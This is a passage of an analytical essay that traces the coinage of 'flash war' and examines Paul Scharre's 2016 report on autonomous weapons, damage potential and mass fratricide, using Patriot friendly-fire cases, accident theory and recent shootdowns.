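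The essay also distinguished violence that begins with a bug or malfunction from violence that begins when machines interact in unforeseen ways. It proposed banning machines from starting any violence, even against other machines, because violence "commits us". A ban limited to weapons that target people would not cover a flash war between uncrewed ships or aircraft.

Some other early critics made related but distinct arguments. Noel Sharkey, a British roboticist and another of ICRAC's founders, had been writing against armed robots since 2007. Judging by their titles, many of his articles in CNAS's bibliography are about protecting civilians. Gubrud (2014), in *Stopping killer robots*, urged opponents of autonomous weapons to stress the threat to global peace as well as the offence to human dignity. He drew a comparison with the Cold War, and his main concern in the article was an arms race,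 which could be dangerous even if no two machines ever fired on each other.

On 16 October 2014, John Borrie, a researcher at the UN's disarmament institute, gave a talk in New York on catastrophic accidents in complex systems. Scharre later cited it in the first footnote of his 2016 report as a related analysis of safety. Judging by its title, the talk relates to the claim that one side's weapons may fail disastrously.

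### Who coined the phrase

CNAS's papers help narrow down when its researchers began using the market comparison in their advice to diplomats. In November 2014, Horowitz and colleagues told UN delegates that autonomous weapons could affect crises, particularly if states feared that an adversary would try to deny them "situational awareness" (knowledge of what was happening around them). They did not mention financial markets or machines reacting to each other.

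The primer for the April 2015 meeting repeated that sentence and added to it. In the version that Bard College's drone centre published as *CNAS Primer on LAWS for UN Delegates*, Scharre, Horowitz and Sayler (2015) warned that interacting autonomous systems could cause unintended escalation in a crisis. They used the 2010 crash as their example and suggested "human circuit breakers" as a safeguard. The primer's file name carries the date 6 April, so the team had made the whole argument, without the term "flash war", six days before the Defense One article.

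Velez-Green is the first person known to have published the phrase, but he may not have coined it. Scharre spoke only a day later and had probably prepared at least some of his remarks in advance. The two worked in the same programme, and "human circuit breaker" appears both in Velez-Green's article and in the primer that his senior colleagues wrote. Either man could have picked up "flash war" from the other, or the phrase could have come from Horowitz, Kelley Sayler or an unrecorded conversation.

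The phrase's absence from the primer is weak evidence that it was new that week. It may already have been coined and left out as too catchy for a briefing paper, although Scharre used it in front of the same diplomats a week later.

The phrase is also easy to invent. Once newspapers had named the "flash crash", anyone worried about automated weapons needed to change only one word, and somebody may have done so before 2015 without attracting attention. Unless an earlier text turns up, the safest description is that "flash war" came from a small team at CNAS in April 2015, and that Velez-Green was the first to use it in print and Scharre did the most to spread it.

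Unlike the phrase, the underlying idea came first from Altmann and other members of ICRAC. They used it to argue for prohibition, whereas the CNAS writers favoured human safeguards and agreed rules. Velez-Green has a stronger claim to the hack-back scenario than to the phrase, since neither of the other two texts contains the scenario.

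## The 2016 report on weapons that keep attacking the wrong targets

CNAS published Scharre's *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* on 29 February 2016. The phrase "flash war", for which people often cite the report, appears only once in its 54 pages, in the conclusion on page 53. Most of the report is about a different danger, that one side's weapons will keep attacking the wrong targets until somebody stops them or they run out of ammunition. The extreme case, "mass fratricide", comes up in the summary, two of the main chapters and the conclusion.

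The first press coverage had the same emphasis. Markoff's (2016) New York Times story, *Report Cites Dangers of Autonomous Weapons*, began with the warning that such weapons could be uncontrollable, either because they were badly designed or because an enemy had hacked or tricked them.

Scharre wrote for defence professionals and deliberately left out law and ethics. He assumed that an autonomous weapon can do its job lawfully under most conditions, and asked only how dangerous it is when it fails. He admitted that this assumption was debatable, but thought it already held in a few settings, such as attacks on undersea military vehicles, where there are no civilians.

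The focus on safety gives militaries a selfish reason for caution, because even a general who doesn't care about the ethics of automated killing will not want his drones to attack his own troops.

Scharre compared autonomous weapons with semi-autonomous ones, rather than with an imaginary weapon that never fails. He argued that an autonomous weapon can do more harm when something goes wrong than an otherwise identical weapon that waits for a person's approval. He accepted that the autonomous weapon might go wrong less often.

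### Damage potential

In the report, an operator controls a weapon effectively if they can predict what it will do in a given setting and can correct it when it does something else. Operational risk is the probability and consequences of losing that control. Scharre used the term "damage potential" for the harm a failing weapon can do before a person can correct it.

A weapon's damage potential depends first on its inherent hazard. A weapon that drops 2,000-pound bombs is more hazardous than one armed with a taser, and one that targets people is more hazardous to civilians than one that targets only tanks or radars. Damage potential also depends on how long it takes to correct the weapon, how quickly it attacks, how much ammunition it carries and how far it can travel. An intercontinental bomber with 40,000 pounds of bombs could do far more damage than a small drone with a pistol, even if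 both were fully autonomous. Scharre told militaries to add up the damage potential of every weapon of the same type in use at one time, since they may all share a flaw.

Scharre listed these factors without combining them. The following formula is a reconstruction and does not appear in his report:

D = h × min(m, w, 1 + s × t)

D is the damage potential of one weapon, and h is the harm done by one wrong attack. The weapon has enough ammunition for m attacks, and w wrong targets are within range. It makes s attacks per minute, and t is the number of minutes between the first wrong attack and when somebody stops the weapon. The smallest of the three numbers in brackets limits the number of wrong attacks. The 1 stands for the first wrong attack, which the operator often cannot prevent because nothing has seemed wrong until then. If n weapons share the flaw, the total damage can reach n × D,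 provided there are enough wrong targets for all of them.

Suppose a weapon carries eight missiles, and its supervisor needs two minutes to notice a mistake and switch the weapon off. If it fires every ten seconds, it will have fired all eight before the supervisor acts, but if it fires every ten minutes, the supervisor can stop it after the first. Scharre similarly wrote that being able to grab the wheel of a self-driving car in dense traffic at high speed gives an inattentive passenger only "the illusion of control".

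For a weapon that waits for approval before each attack, t is effectively zero, so a single failure causes at most one wrong attack if the operator then refuses the rest. This is the main reason Scharre thought autonomy inherently carries a higher damage potential.

The formula counts only wrong attacks, but a weapon that ignores its operators can cause trouble without firing. Scharre, who credited the point to John Borrie, compared such a weapon to a "mad guard dog" that no longer obeys commands. The weapon's own side might have to keep out of the area, as it would with a minefield.

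### Four weapons with the same faulty seeker

Scharre illustrated the argument with four ways of attacking enemy radars. Two are existing weapons, the HARM missile and the Harpy loitering munition. The other two are hypothetical drones that carry several missiles and return to base. One drone sends an operator the details of each radar it finds, perhaps with a picture of the surroundings, and fires only if the operator approves. The other fires without approval. In his example, all four use the same seeker and the same targeting software, which mistakes friendly or civilian objects for enemy radars.

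The HARM has little opportunity to hit the wrong targets. Its flight is short and its seeker has a narrow field of view, so it endangers a friendly radar only if the radar happens to be in the small area the seeker covers. If one missile hits the wrong target, the crew can decide not to fire any more.

A Harpy searches for much longer and over a wider area than a HARM, so it is much more likely to come across a friendly radar. Scharre concluded that its damage potential is greater than the HARM's even if the warheads are the same size. For a single Harpy, though, the difference is mainly in probability, because either weapon can hit at most one wrong target. The Harpy's disadvantage is clearer when a military has launched many, because the operators may be unable to recall those already in the air.

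The drone that needs approval can also search for a long time, but it can fire each missile only at the one target an operator has approved. The operator might approve a bad request, see the result and refuse the next one. The autonomous drone could keep attacking the wrong targets until it ran out of missiles. Scharre thought it might stay in the air for 8 to 24 hours, depending on its design, and roam over thousands of miles.

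A hypothetical example shows how much the totals differ between weapons. Suppose an air force has thirty HARMs, thirty Harpies and thirty drones that carry six missiles each, and a software update has made their seekers treat an ally's radars as hostile. The air force launches all thirty weapons of one type at about the same time. Each HARM has a 1 in 10 chance of coming across an allied radar, and each Harpy has an 8 in 10 chance. Each drone flies long enough to find six.

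| Weapon | Who chooses the radar | Time in the air | Allied radars hit by thirty weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| HARM | The crew, before launch | About 4.5 minutes | About 3 |
| Harpy | The weapon | Over 2.5 hours | About 24 |
| Drone that needs approval | An operator, before each shot | Many hours | 0 to 30 |
| Autonomous drone | The drone | Many hours | 180 |

The number of radars hit by the drones that need approval depends on what their operators do. If the operators recognise their ally's radars in the pictures, they will refuse every request and the drones will hit nothing. If each of thirty operators approves one bad request before learning of the problem, the drones will hit thirty radars, which is more than the Harpies would. Having a person approve each shot does much more good if the operators talk to each other. For example, if the drones find their first radars ten minutes apart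 and news of the first mistake reaches every operator within fifteen minutes, only two radars are lost.

Before launching, a HARM crew can consider whether a particular radar is close to civilians, but a Harpy's operators can judge only whether it is acceptable to attack radars in the area in general.

A Harpy cannot return, so launching one is already a decision to use force. A country can send out a reusable drone without deciding to use force, which is why the armed patrols Scharre imagined could start a war by accident.

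### Whether people err differently and copies alike

The mass fratricide claim depends on Scharre's contrast between people, whose errors he considered "idiosyncratic", and copies of a program, which err alike.

The argument is that machines' errors can be harder to absorb because they cluster, even if people and machines make the same number of errors on average. Suppose an army has 1,000 soldiers, and each has a 1 per cent chance of attacking the wrong target on a given day. If their mistakes are independent, the army will suffer about ten a day and almost never more than thirty. If the soldiers are replaced with 1,000 copies of a weapon whose shared flaw makes them all attack the wrong target on one day in a hundred, the average is still ten mistakes a day, but all 1,000 happen on the same day. An army can absorb about ten accidents a day more easily than 1,000 at once.

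Scharre's best example of copies of a system failing together is the F-22's first deployment to the Pacific, when eight of the fighters crossed the international date line and their onboard computers shut down. The designers obviously knew about the date line, but testing had not revealed how crossing it would affect the software.

Large programs probably contain many such flaws. Scharre cited an estimate that rigorous testing can reduce software errors to between 0.1 and 0.5 per 1,000 lines of code. At that rate, the more than 20 million lines in the F-35 fighter would contain at least 2,000 to 10,000 errors, and every aircraft running the same version would share them.

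But most of these errors would be harmless, and the F-22s did not attack anybody. To cause mass fratricide, a bug would have to make the weapons pick wrong targets rather than shut down or miss. Many weapons would also have to meet the conditions that trigger the bug before anyone could respond, with friendly forces in range. The report contains no case in which all these conditions were met. Hacking is a more plausible cause, because an attacker can choose both the effect and the moment. Scharre also pointed out that soldiers who heard a radio order to attack their own side would probably dismiss it as a trick.

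The other half of the claim, that people err in different ways, is weaker than it looks. Armies work hard to make soldiers behave alike, and giving them the same training, doctrine and displays can lead many of them to the same mistake. The report itself includes examples. After American Patriot missile batteries shot down friendly aircraft in 2003, an army investigation criticised the whole Patriot community for "trusting the system without question". NASA's managers were similarly overconfident. The physicist Richard Feynman found that estimates of the chance of losing a space shuttle ranged from about 1 in 100, among working engineers, to 1 in 100,000, among managers.

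Scharre's favourite example of human judgement can support either side. In September 1983, a Soviet warning system reported five incoming American missiles. Soviet doctrine required the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, to report an attack, but he thought the alarm made no sense and reported a malfunction instead. A machine would have followed its program, but the doctrine was meant to make every officer respond in the same way too, and nobody knows how many of Petrov's colleagues would have obeyed it.

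In a large force, even a slight correlation between mistakes makes their daily number vary much more. Among the 1,000 soldiers, that number has a standard deviation of about 3 if the mistakes are independent. If the correlation between any two soldiers' mistakes is just 0.01, the standard deviation rises to about 10. For the 1,000 identical weapons, it is about 100. Scharre was right that copies are worse, but people's mistakes are neither completely independent nor perfectly correlated, and nobody has measured how correlated they are.

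A more serious problem for his argument is that people may make the same mistake as the machine they supervise. An operator who sees only the seeker's conclusion, "enemy radar", has little reason to disagree, while one who sees a photograph may notice something the software missed. Scharre described a study of image-recognition programs that labelled patterns resembling static or wavy lines as animals and other objects, with more than 99.6 per cent confidence. Almost anyone would have caught those errors. The value of a human check therefore depends on whether the person has information that does not come from the same faulty source.

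Militaries can also reduce shared failures by using different machines. According to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, Ukraine uses around 400 types of drone, and one bug is unlikely to affect them all. But CSIS also describes the software that armies are building to coordinate hundreds or thousands of drones at once, and expects it to eventually select targets by itself. A flaw in that software could send every type of drone after the same wrong target, even if the drones' own software had nothing in common. In the formula, n would be the number of weapons the coordinating software directs.

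### The person as circuit breaker

Scharre distinguished three jobs a person may do in an attack. An essential operator does something the weapon cannot, such as steering. A moral agent judges whether the attack is justified. A fail-safe steps in when the weapon malfunctions or circumstances change.

His example of all three comes from the air war over Kosovo. On 17 April 1999, the crew of an American F-15E guided a bomb towards a suspected radar in Serbia, using a camera in the bomb's nose. Twelve seconds before impact, the picture became clear enough to show what looked like a church steeple. With three seconds left, the weapons officer steered the bomb into an empty field.

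Machines may take over the steering, and perhaps do it better, but Scharre thought the other two jobs would be much harder to automate. His model was C-RAM, an American system that shoots down rockets and mortar rounds aimed at bases. C-RAM tracks the incoming rounds, aims the gun and marks off the airspace around friendly aircraft so that it will not fire there. A person then checks that the target is a rocket or mortar round and that no friendly aircraft are in the way, and presses a button to allow the shot. The software tracks aircraft better than a person does, but the person is there to catch problems its designers did not foresee.

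Scharre compared a person to a circuit breaker in a financial market because the person separates each attack from the next, so one failure does not automatically lead to many. The pause between attacks makes the system less "tightly coupled", a term he took from the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory of accidents. The pause does not guarantee that the first attack will be correct. People were in the loop for both of the Patriot's mistakes, but they stopped using the weapon normally before it could make many more.

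Scharre acknowledged in the report that in war, unlike in a market, nobody can call "time out" for both sides. He argued that militaries would therefore have to build in their own fail-safes, which are a good safeguard against mass fratricide but only a partial one against a flash war.

Supervising a weapon remotely is less reliable than standing near it, where a person can shut it down by hand if it malfunctions. A remote supervisor has only software to rely on, and a hacker who broke into that software might start an attack and lock out the supervisor at the same time.

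The Department of Defense's 2023 directive defines a supervised weapon as one designed so that operators can stop it "before unacceptable levels of damage occur", a standard that resembles Scharre's damage potential. By that test, a weapon that empties its magazine before anyone can react is hardly supervised, even if someone is watching it. But the directive does not define "unacceptable", and it allows for some risk of failure so that weapons can still carry out their missions.

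### When the radio link fails

A person cannot interrupt a drone that has lost contact. Scharre set out three rules that a military might program into an uncrewed vehicle for this situation:

- Fail-safe: the vehicle attacks only targets that people approved earlier. If something attacks it, it may use jamming or other non-lethal measures but may not shoot back.
- Fail-dangerous: the vehicle still attacks only approved targets, but it may use limited and proportional lethal force to defend itself.
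- Fail-deadly: the vehicle may defend itself and may also attack new targets that it finds.

Scharre doubted that many missions would need the fail-deadly rule, since a person in a nearby aircraft could usually approve targets over a short-range link that is hard to jam. He also rejected cutting the link to keep hackers out, because they might still get in during maintenance, for example through an infected USB drive, and the owners would then have no way to regain control. But he thought the fail-dangerous rule "might be warranted" because it would help a military keep its vehicles.

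Allowing a vehicle to shoot only in self-defence is a sensible compromise for mass fratricide, because it can do much less damage than one that hunts for new targets. This may also be the most important rule for a flash war. Both sides' drones followed something like it in the hypothetical clash between two drone patrols. Proportional replies should keep such an exchange from growing, but the rule doesn't provide a way to end it.

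The fail-safe rule would break this chain even if only one side adopted it, because that side's drone would not return fire. That side would lose some drones, which a government might well accept since nobody is on board. Scharre did not discuss this trade-off. His three rules describe how one side's vehicle should behave, and he did not consider what happens when two vehicles with such rules meet.

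Most drones still have a crude version of the fail-safe rule by default. CSIS reported in mid-2026 that a typical drone crashes or drifts off course if jamming or distance cuts its link. CSIS judged that nobody had yet fielded a drone that could carry out a whole mission by itself, from planning the route to choosing how to strike, though Russia had come closest with its V2U. As such drones spread, more militaries will have to choose one of Scharre's rules deliberately.

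### Human-machine teams and common rules

In the report, Scharre recommends combining people and machines "whenever possible". He calls this "centaur warfighting", after a form of chess in which a person and a computer play as a team. In 2016 he believed that such teams played better than people or computers alone. He conceded in a footnote that the person added nothing in very fast games and might do harm, and he predicted that computers would improve until the same was true at any speed. Chess programs have largely reached that point.

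This weakens the analogy more than it weakens the recommendation. A human partner in chess is useful only if the team plays better, but a human fail-safe can be useful even if the machine makes better decisions on average, as long as the person catches some of its worst mistakes. Still, the problem seen in the fast games could also arise in missile defence, where a person may have no time to think.

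Scharre accepted that militaries need supervised autonomous defences against large rocket and missile attacks. He saw much less need for fully autonomous weapons, and hardly any for ones that target people, because attackers on foot move slowly enough for someone to approve each shot. He wrote that some failures are inevitable over years of use, so the military necessity of an autonomous weapon "must be quite high" to justify the risk. He left that judgement to each state, and noted that a country whose survival was at stake might logically accept more risk than others.

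He asked governments to be more open about their policies and to agree on common norms, the "rules of the road" he had proposed in Geneva, but he did not call for a ban. The precedents he mentioned were agreements on nuclear weapons, weapons in space, missile defences and intermediate-range missiles. Some of these agreements prohibited whole classes of weapon, and he did not explain why autonomous weapons should have norms instead.

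The term "flash war" appears only once in the report, in this passage. The case for common rules rests mainly on the danger that rival systems will set each other off, and the report's main evidence for that danger is about two pages on the 2010 stock-market crash.

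## The accident theory and friendly-fire cases behind the 2016 report

Scharre supported his warning about one side's weapons by applying Charles Perrow's theory of accidents to the Patriot, an American air defence system that shot down two friendly aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. He concluded that autonomous weapons will eventually fail badly, however carefully a military builds and tests them.

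### Normal accidents and safe submarines

Perrow argued that some accidents come from how a system's parts are connected, even when everyone does their job reasonably well. In a complex system, parts that seem unrelated can affect one another in ways nobody foresaw. If the parts are also tightly coupled, one failure sets off the next before anyone can respond. Perrow called the resulting accidents "normal" because he thought such a system was bound to have them eventually, even if rarely.

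The standard example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant on 28 March 1979. Moisture from a leaking seal got into an unrelated system, which shut off two pumps that cooled the reactor. Emergency pumps started, but somebody had left a valve in their pipes closed, and a repair tag hid the valve's indicator light. The reactor shut itself down, but its core was still hot, so the pressure rose until a relief valve opened. That valve stuck open, draining water from the core, and its indicator light failed too. These faults combined within 13 seconds. The operators, in a control room with some 2,000 alarms, took eight minutes to find the closed valve and two hours and twenty minutes to find the open one. Nobody died, but the clean-up cost $1 billion.

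Scharre took from this that people may be unable to correct a machine in time because they cannot tell what it is doing.

The theory is a weak guide to policy because it gives no accident rate, and a general deciding whether to buy a weapon needs to know roughly how often it will fail. An accident that is "inevitable" over a long enough period might happen next year or in five centuries, so no safety record, however long, could prove the theory wrong.

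Other researchers, including Karl Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe, study "high-reliability organisations", which run dangerous systems for years with very few accidents. Air traffic controllers and the deck crews of aircraft carriers are common examples. These organisations train their people heavily, expect things to go wrong and learn from near misses.

Scharre's example was SUBSAFE, a programme the US Navy started after it lost the submarine *Thresher* in 1963. It sets strict standards for the design, materials, construction and testing of submarines. A rear admiral told Congress in 2003 that the Navy had lost 16 submarines outside combat between 1915 and 1963, and only one since. That one, the *Scorpion*, was not SUBSAFE-certified. At the old rate, the Navy would have lost about 13 in the 40 years after 1963. Newer submarines were probably safer anyway, but that is unlikely to explain the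 whole improvement.

Scharre doubted that militaries could repeat this success with autonomous weapons. The American submarine force is small and unusual, and most of the American armed forces do not work as it does. Other countries' submarine forces do not either, and the Soviet and Russian accident rate is far higher. He thought it would be "effectively impossible" to hold every autonomous weapon in many countries to the same standard. He added that militaries have been careless even with nuclear weapons. In 2007 an American bomber crew unknowingly flew six nuclear weapons from North Dakota to Louisiana, and nobody noticed until the next day.

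Enemies make the problem harder. Everyone at a power plant wants it to run safely, but an enemy will look for ways to hack or deceive a weapon. We can learn little from the record of SUBSAFE, the US Navy's submarine safety program, about failures that somebody is trying to cause.

These are good reasons to think high reliability would be hard to spread, but a country might still achieve it, for example by giving autonomous weapons only to a few units with standards as strict as the submarine force's.

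### How the Patriot came to be trusted

The Patriot can run in semi-automatic mode, where an operator must approve each shot, or in automatic mode, where the system fires unless an operator stops it. Hawley (2017), in *Patriot Wars*, traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, a 1970s system for destroying nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Safeguard's designers could accept a high risk of mistakes because the alternative was a nuclear strike. The Patriot operates at much lower altitudes, where friendly aircraft fly.

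Hawley, an army psychologist who began working on the Patriot in the late 1970s, recalls that the early guidance for crews was not to use the automatic mode. But ballistic missiles arrive too quickly for people to manage every step, so crews used that mode against Iraq's Scuds in the 1991 Gulf War. The army came home with great confidence in the system, then cut the crews' training and put less experienced people at the controls. Hawley wrote a paper in 1992 warning of the dangers of automated air defence, but did not publish it.

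The Patriots' job in 2003 was to shoot down ballistic missiles. They had no general role against aircraft, though they could defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars. According to the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, the coalition deployed about 60 Patriot batteries and made some 41,000 flights. The batteries engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles and probably stopped them all. They also shot down two friendly aircraft, so 2 of their 11 engagements, or 18 per cent, were against their own side.

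### The British Tornado

A Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a Royal Air Force Tornado as it returned from a mission over Iraq, killing both crew members. Scharre dates the shootdown to 24 March. The British Ministry of Defence's official summary, *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), puts it at 2:48 a.m. local time on 23 March.

The Tornado had just begun its descent when the Patriot's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile heading straight for the battery. The computer's criteria were very broad because its programmers had based them on missiles from around the world, rather than on those Iraq was likely to have. The battery also sent the aircraft an "identification friend or foe" (IFF) signal, which a friendly aircraft should answer automatically. The Tornado did not answer, probably because its IFF equipment had lost power without any warning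 to the crew.

The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide and fired on the Tornado. They were following the rules of engagement and had been trained to react quickly and trust the system. The inquiry found that if they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed.

They also knew very little about the aircraft around them. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they could reach their headquarters only through a neighbouring battery. The inquiry called this "autonomous" operation, meaning that the battery was working alone, not that it chose its own targets. The battery also lacked the codes for a simpler IFF mode that all coalition aircraft used.

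Scharre described the shootdown as the failure of three "separate, independent systems": the computer's classification, IFF and the operator. The British findings suggest they were not very independent. The computer classified the Tornado as a missile partly because it received no IFF reply, and the operator was relying on the computer.

If three independent safeguards each fail once in a hundred times, all three will fail together once in a million times. If the failure of one usually makes the other two fail, the chance of all three failing is closer to one in a hundred.

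### The American F/A-18

After the loss of the Tornado, commanders wanted an additional check before any Patriot fired, so they had the batteries keep their launchers on standby. This let the system stay in automatic mode without firing. On 2 April the system falsely reported an incoming ballistic missile, probably because of electromagnetic interference between radars. The officer directing the batteries ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready."

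Hawley explains that the officer only wanted to prepare to fire. But the batteries were still in automatic mode, so the first launcher to become ready fired by itself. As the interceptor neared the supposed target, it switched on its own seeker. The seeker detected a US Navy F/A-18 instead of a missile, and the interceptor killed the pilot. Hawley's explanation of this last step is plausible, but army investigators had not settled it when Scharre wrote his report.

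An army board recommended reprimanding the officer for failing to abort the shot once the missile was in the air. Hawley thought this unfair because the crews had done what they were trained to do.

The loss of the F/A-18 fits Perrow's theory well. A false radar track, a misunderstood setting and a passing aircraft combined in a way nobody had foreseen, and the standby order, a safeguard added after the earlier accident, contributed. The Tornado's loss fits less well because many of the problems behind it were already known. The Defense Science Board noted that IFF had performed badly in many exercises and was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, adds that the Patriot had misclassified targets in earlier tests. A high-reliability organisation might have prevented the Tornado's loss, but the army did not act on years of warnings.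 This is a reason to doubt that militaries will become such organisations when they adopt autonomous weapons.

The Defense Science Board counted one more friendly-fire incident involving the Patriot. A battery's radar locked onto an American F-16, whose pilot mistook the battery for an enemy one and destroyed the radar, killing nobody. Of the three incidents, this is the closest to a flash war because one weapon's behaviour provoked an attack by another, but a human pilot decided to fire.

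### The arithmetic of rare failures

The Defense Science Board estimated that Patriot batteries could have observed friendly aircraft "in the millions" of cases, so even a very unlikely failure might bring one down. The estimate may have come from multiplying 60 batteries by 41,000 flights, which gives 2.46 million. This figure is rough because most batteries could not have observed every flight, and some may have observed the same flight more than once.

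Scharre used the estimate to show how a small risk can mislead policymakers. They would probably reject a weapon with a 1 in 10 chance of attacking friendly forces in each encounter. The expected number of mistaken attacks is that chance multiplied by the number of encounters, so even a 1 in 10,000 chance, which sounds safe, would produce about 100 mistaken attacks in a million encounters and about 246 in 2.46 million.

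The real Patriot had two shootdowns in 2.46 million observations, or about one in 1.2 million, a rate over 100 times lower than the one in Scharre's example. His calculation is a useful warning about small probabilities, but it is not an estimate for any existing weapon.

The expected number depends only on the average chance of a mistake. The claim that accidents are practically certain also assumes that encounters are independent, meaning that a mistake in one does not change the chance of a mistake in another. If *p* is the chance of a mistake and *N* is the number of encounters, the chance of at least one mistake is then 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ. At the Patriot's rate, the chance of at least one shootdown in a war the size of the 2003 invasion is about 86 per cent.

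In practice, mistakes cluster. A friendly aircraft with broken IFF equipment descending towards a Patriot battery was in far more danger than one flying past with working equipment. As with copies of a weapon that share a flaw, the average can stay the same while most campaigns have no mistakes and a few have many. Clustering therefore weakens the claim that a serious accident is certain in any particular war, even though it increases the risk of mass fratricide.

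The arithmetic also leaves out how people respond to the first few accidents. An air force would step in before its own missiles had shot down 100 of its aircraft. To reach that number, a weapon would have to make mistakes faster than commanders could recognise and stop them.

### Whether people prevented more shootdowns

Scharre writes in the report that humans were in the loop for both shootdowns. That is true of the Tornado, where an operator approved the shot. But the battery that hit the F/A-18 was in automatic mode, according to the same report, so people were at most on the loop. They did not prevent the first mistake in either case.

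Scharre argued that human operators had prevented a series of friendly-fire accidents, because a Patriot that nobody could watch or switch off could have shot down many more friendly aircraft. He thought the accident that destroyed the F/A-18 was so odd that it was unlikely to happen again. But he expected that the conditions behind the Tornado's loss would have recurred, since Patriot crews had repeatedly "fired" on friendly aircraft in training.

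An autonomous battery probably would have shot down more aircraft, but the history does not show that having a person approve each shot kept the number at two. The shootdowns were about ten days apart, and commanders responded to each. They put the launchers on standby after the Tornado, and after the F/A-18 the Air Force stopped Patriot units from firing without its permission, even in self-defence. They could have done much the same with an autonomous battery if they could still reach it by radio or send somebody to turn it off. The events of 2003 are therefore better evidence for being able to switch a weapon off than for having a person approve every attack. Scharre's scenario gets much of its force from his assumption that nobody could switch the weapon off.

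Switching a weapon off can also be dangerous. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for a battery to ask the Air Force for permission, so the new rule effectively kept the Patriots from being used against them. Luckily, Iraq fired no more missiles. If it had, commanders would have had to choose between risking their aircraft and leaving their troops exposed.

After more than 35 years with the system, Hawley had become pessimistic about human supervision. An army general described the operators' job to him as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". People are bad at watching a machine that is nearly always right, and they lose the skills they will need when it is wrong. The army has since improved the training and taught crews to question the computer, but Hawley reported in 2017 that similar mistakes still occurred in tests, particularly when events did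 not follow the script.

### The false alarm of 1983

Just after midnight on 26 September 1983, Soviet satellites registered sunlight reflecting off clouds as missile launches, a false alarm that Stanislav Petrov dismissed. The timing was dangerous because, as Scharre's 2018 book *Army of None* recounts, the Soviet military had shot down a Korean airliner that strayed into its airspace three weeks earlier, killing 269 people, and was on alert for American retaliation.

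Petrov thought it made no sense for the United States to start a nuclear war with only five missiles. This judgement depended on knowledge that did not come from the satellites. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had no comparable reason to doubt their display, and they had much less information from other sources.

Nobody knows what Petrov's superiors would have done with a report of an attack, so the case does not show that he prevented a nuclear war. They could have used the hotline to Washington, but an American denial would have been weak evidence, since the United States would probably not have admitted to a real attack. One good decision also doesn't show how often people get such things right, and people were also in control of the Soviet forces that shot down the airliner.

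Petrov's reasoning would not have suited every alarm. In 1995 Russian officers detected a single rocket from Norway that resembled an American submarine missile. One missile was too few for a full attack, but it could have been meant to blind Russian satellites before a larger attack. The warning reached President Yeltsin before officers established that the rocket was carrying instruments to study the northern lights. In 1979 a training tape left in a computer made it look to American officers as though a Soviet attack had begun. They relied instead on their radars, and rejected the warning because the radars showed no missiles.

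These alarms are a reason to give people some time and a second source of information before they act. A machine could do some of the checking, for example by comparing satellite warnings with radar. Petrov's advantage over a machine was that he could notice a problem the designers had not anticipated. But he had minutes to think, which a flash war might not allow.

### Friendly fire since 2024

More recent accidents also test whether a person who approves each shot can stop a series of mistaken shots. On 22 December 2024, the American cruiser *Gettysburg* was protecting an aircraft carrier in the Red Sea from missiles and drones fired by the Houthis, a Yemeni rebel group. Its crew shot down an F/A-18 that was coming in to land, having mistaken it for an anti-ship missile. Both aviators ejected in time. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that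 the ship fired at another F/A-18 about a minute later, and that the missile passed one or two plane lengths behind it.

People decided to fire both missiles. The crew either ignored or did not hear calls to cease fire, and a minute was not long enough for them to realise their mistake. This is evidence against relying on a human circuit breaker when attacks follow each other closely.

The ship's IFF system had also failed several times, and the people on duty did not know that it was not working. The data link that shared aircraft positions was unreliable too. Navy officers told reporters that the IFF software problem was not limited to one cruiser, and that the service had spent over $55 million correcting faults in Aegis, the combat system on these ships. So the ships shared a software flaw of the kind Scharre worried about, although its only known result was the attack on these two aircraft.

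The investigators nevertheless held the captain responsible, calling the decision to fire "neither responsible nor prudent". They also found that the cruiser had spent only 7 of the previous 45 days with the carrier's group. The U.S. Fleet Forces Command press release *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) lists poor training, backup and cohesion as causes and does not mention the software. *Five minutes of chaos* (Seck, 2025) summarizes the findings more fairly, giving weight to both rushed training and failed equipment.

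A worse accident followed on 2 March 2026, during the American war with Iran, when Kuwaiti forces shot down three American F-15E fighters. All six crew members survived. The first official statement, CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026), attributed the losses to Kuwaiti air defences. Two days later, press reports citing unnamed sources blamed a single Kuwaiti fighter that had launched three missiles. TWZ's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Hornet Responsible For Shooting Down Three USAF F-15E Strike Eagles* (2026) could not confirm this. AVweb's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Suspected in Downing of Three U.S. F-15Es* reported that the pilot may have been responding to Iranian drones. In September, Valduga's *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo* (2026) reported that the Congressional Research Service had listed all three losses as friendly fire.

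If the press reports are right, one pilot made the same mistake three times in a row. Scharre's case for human approval depends on the person learning something between attacks and refusing the next one. A pilot who believes a whole group of aircraft is hostile may approve every shot.

The US military lost an F-16 near the Strait of Hormuz on 4 December 2026. *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after ‘incorrect targeting’* (Slayton, 2026) reported a preliminary finding that another American aircraft had targeted the F-16 by mistake. The pilot ejected safely, and the investigation continues.

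None of these inquiries or reports blames an autonomous weapon or describes mass fratricide by such weapons. This is only weak evidence that the weapons are safe. Militaries have had little experience with weapons that search wide areas and choose their own targets. All of these cases also involve aircraft lost in American or coalition operations, and such losses are hard to conceal. An army whose drones had attacked its own troops might well keep the failure secret, and even the Defense Science Board published only a summary of its report on the Patriot.

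## The 2018 book's case for a war started by interacting machines

Scharre's 2016 report contained one sentence on flash war, but Part IV of his book *Army of None*, published in April 2018, is titled "Flash War". That part (chapters 13 to 15) is about machines that compete with each other, while Part III, "Runaway Gun" (chapters 9 to 12), is about one side's weapons failing. Scharre discusses crises separately in chapter 18, "Playing with Fire", and possible rules in chapters 19 and 21.

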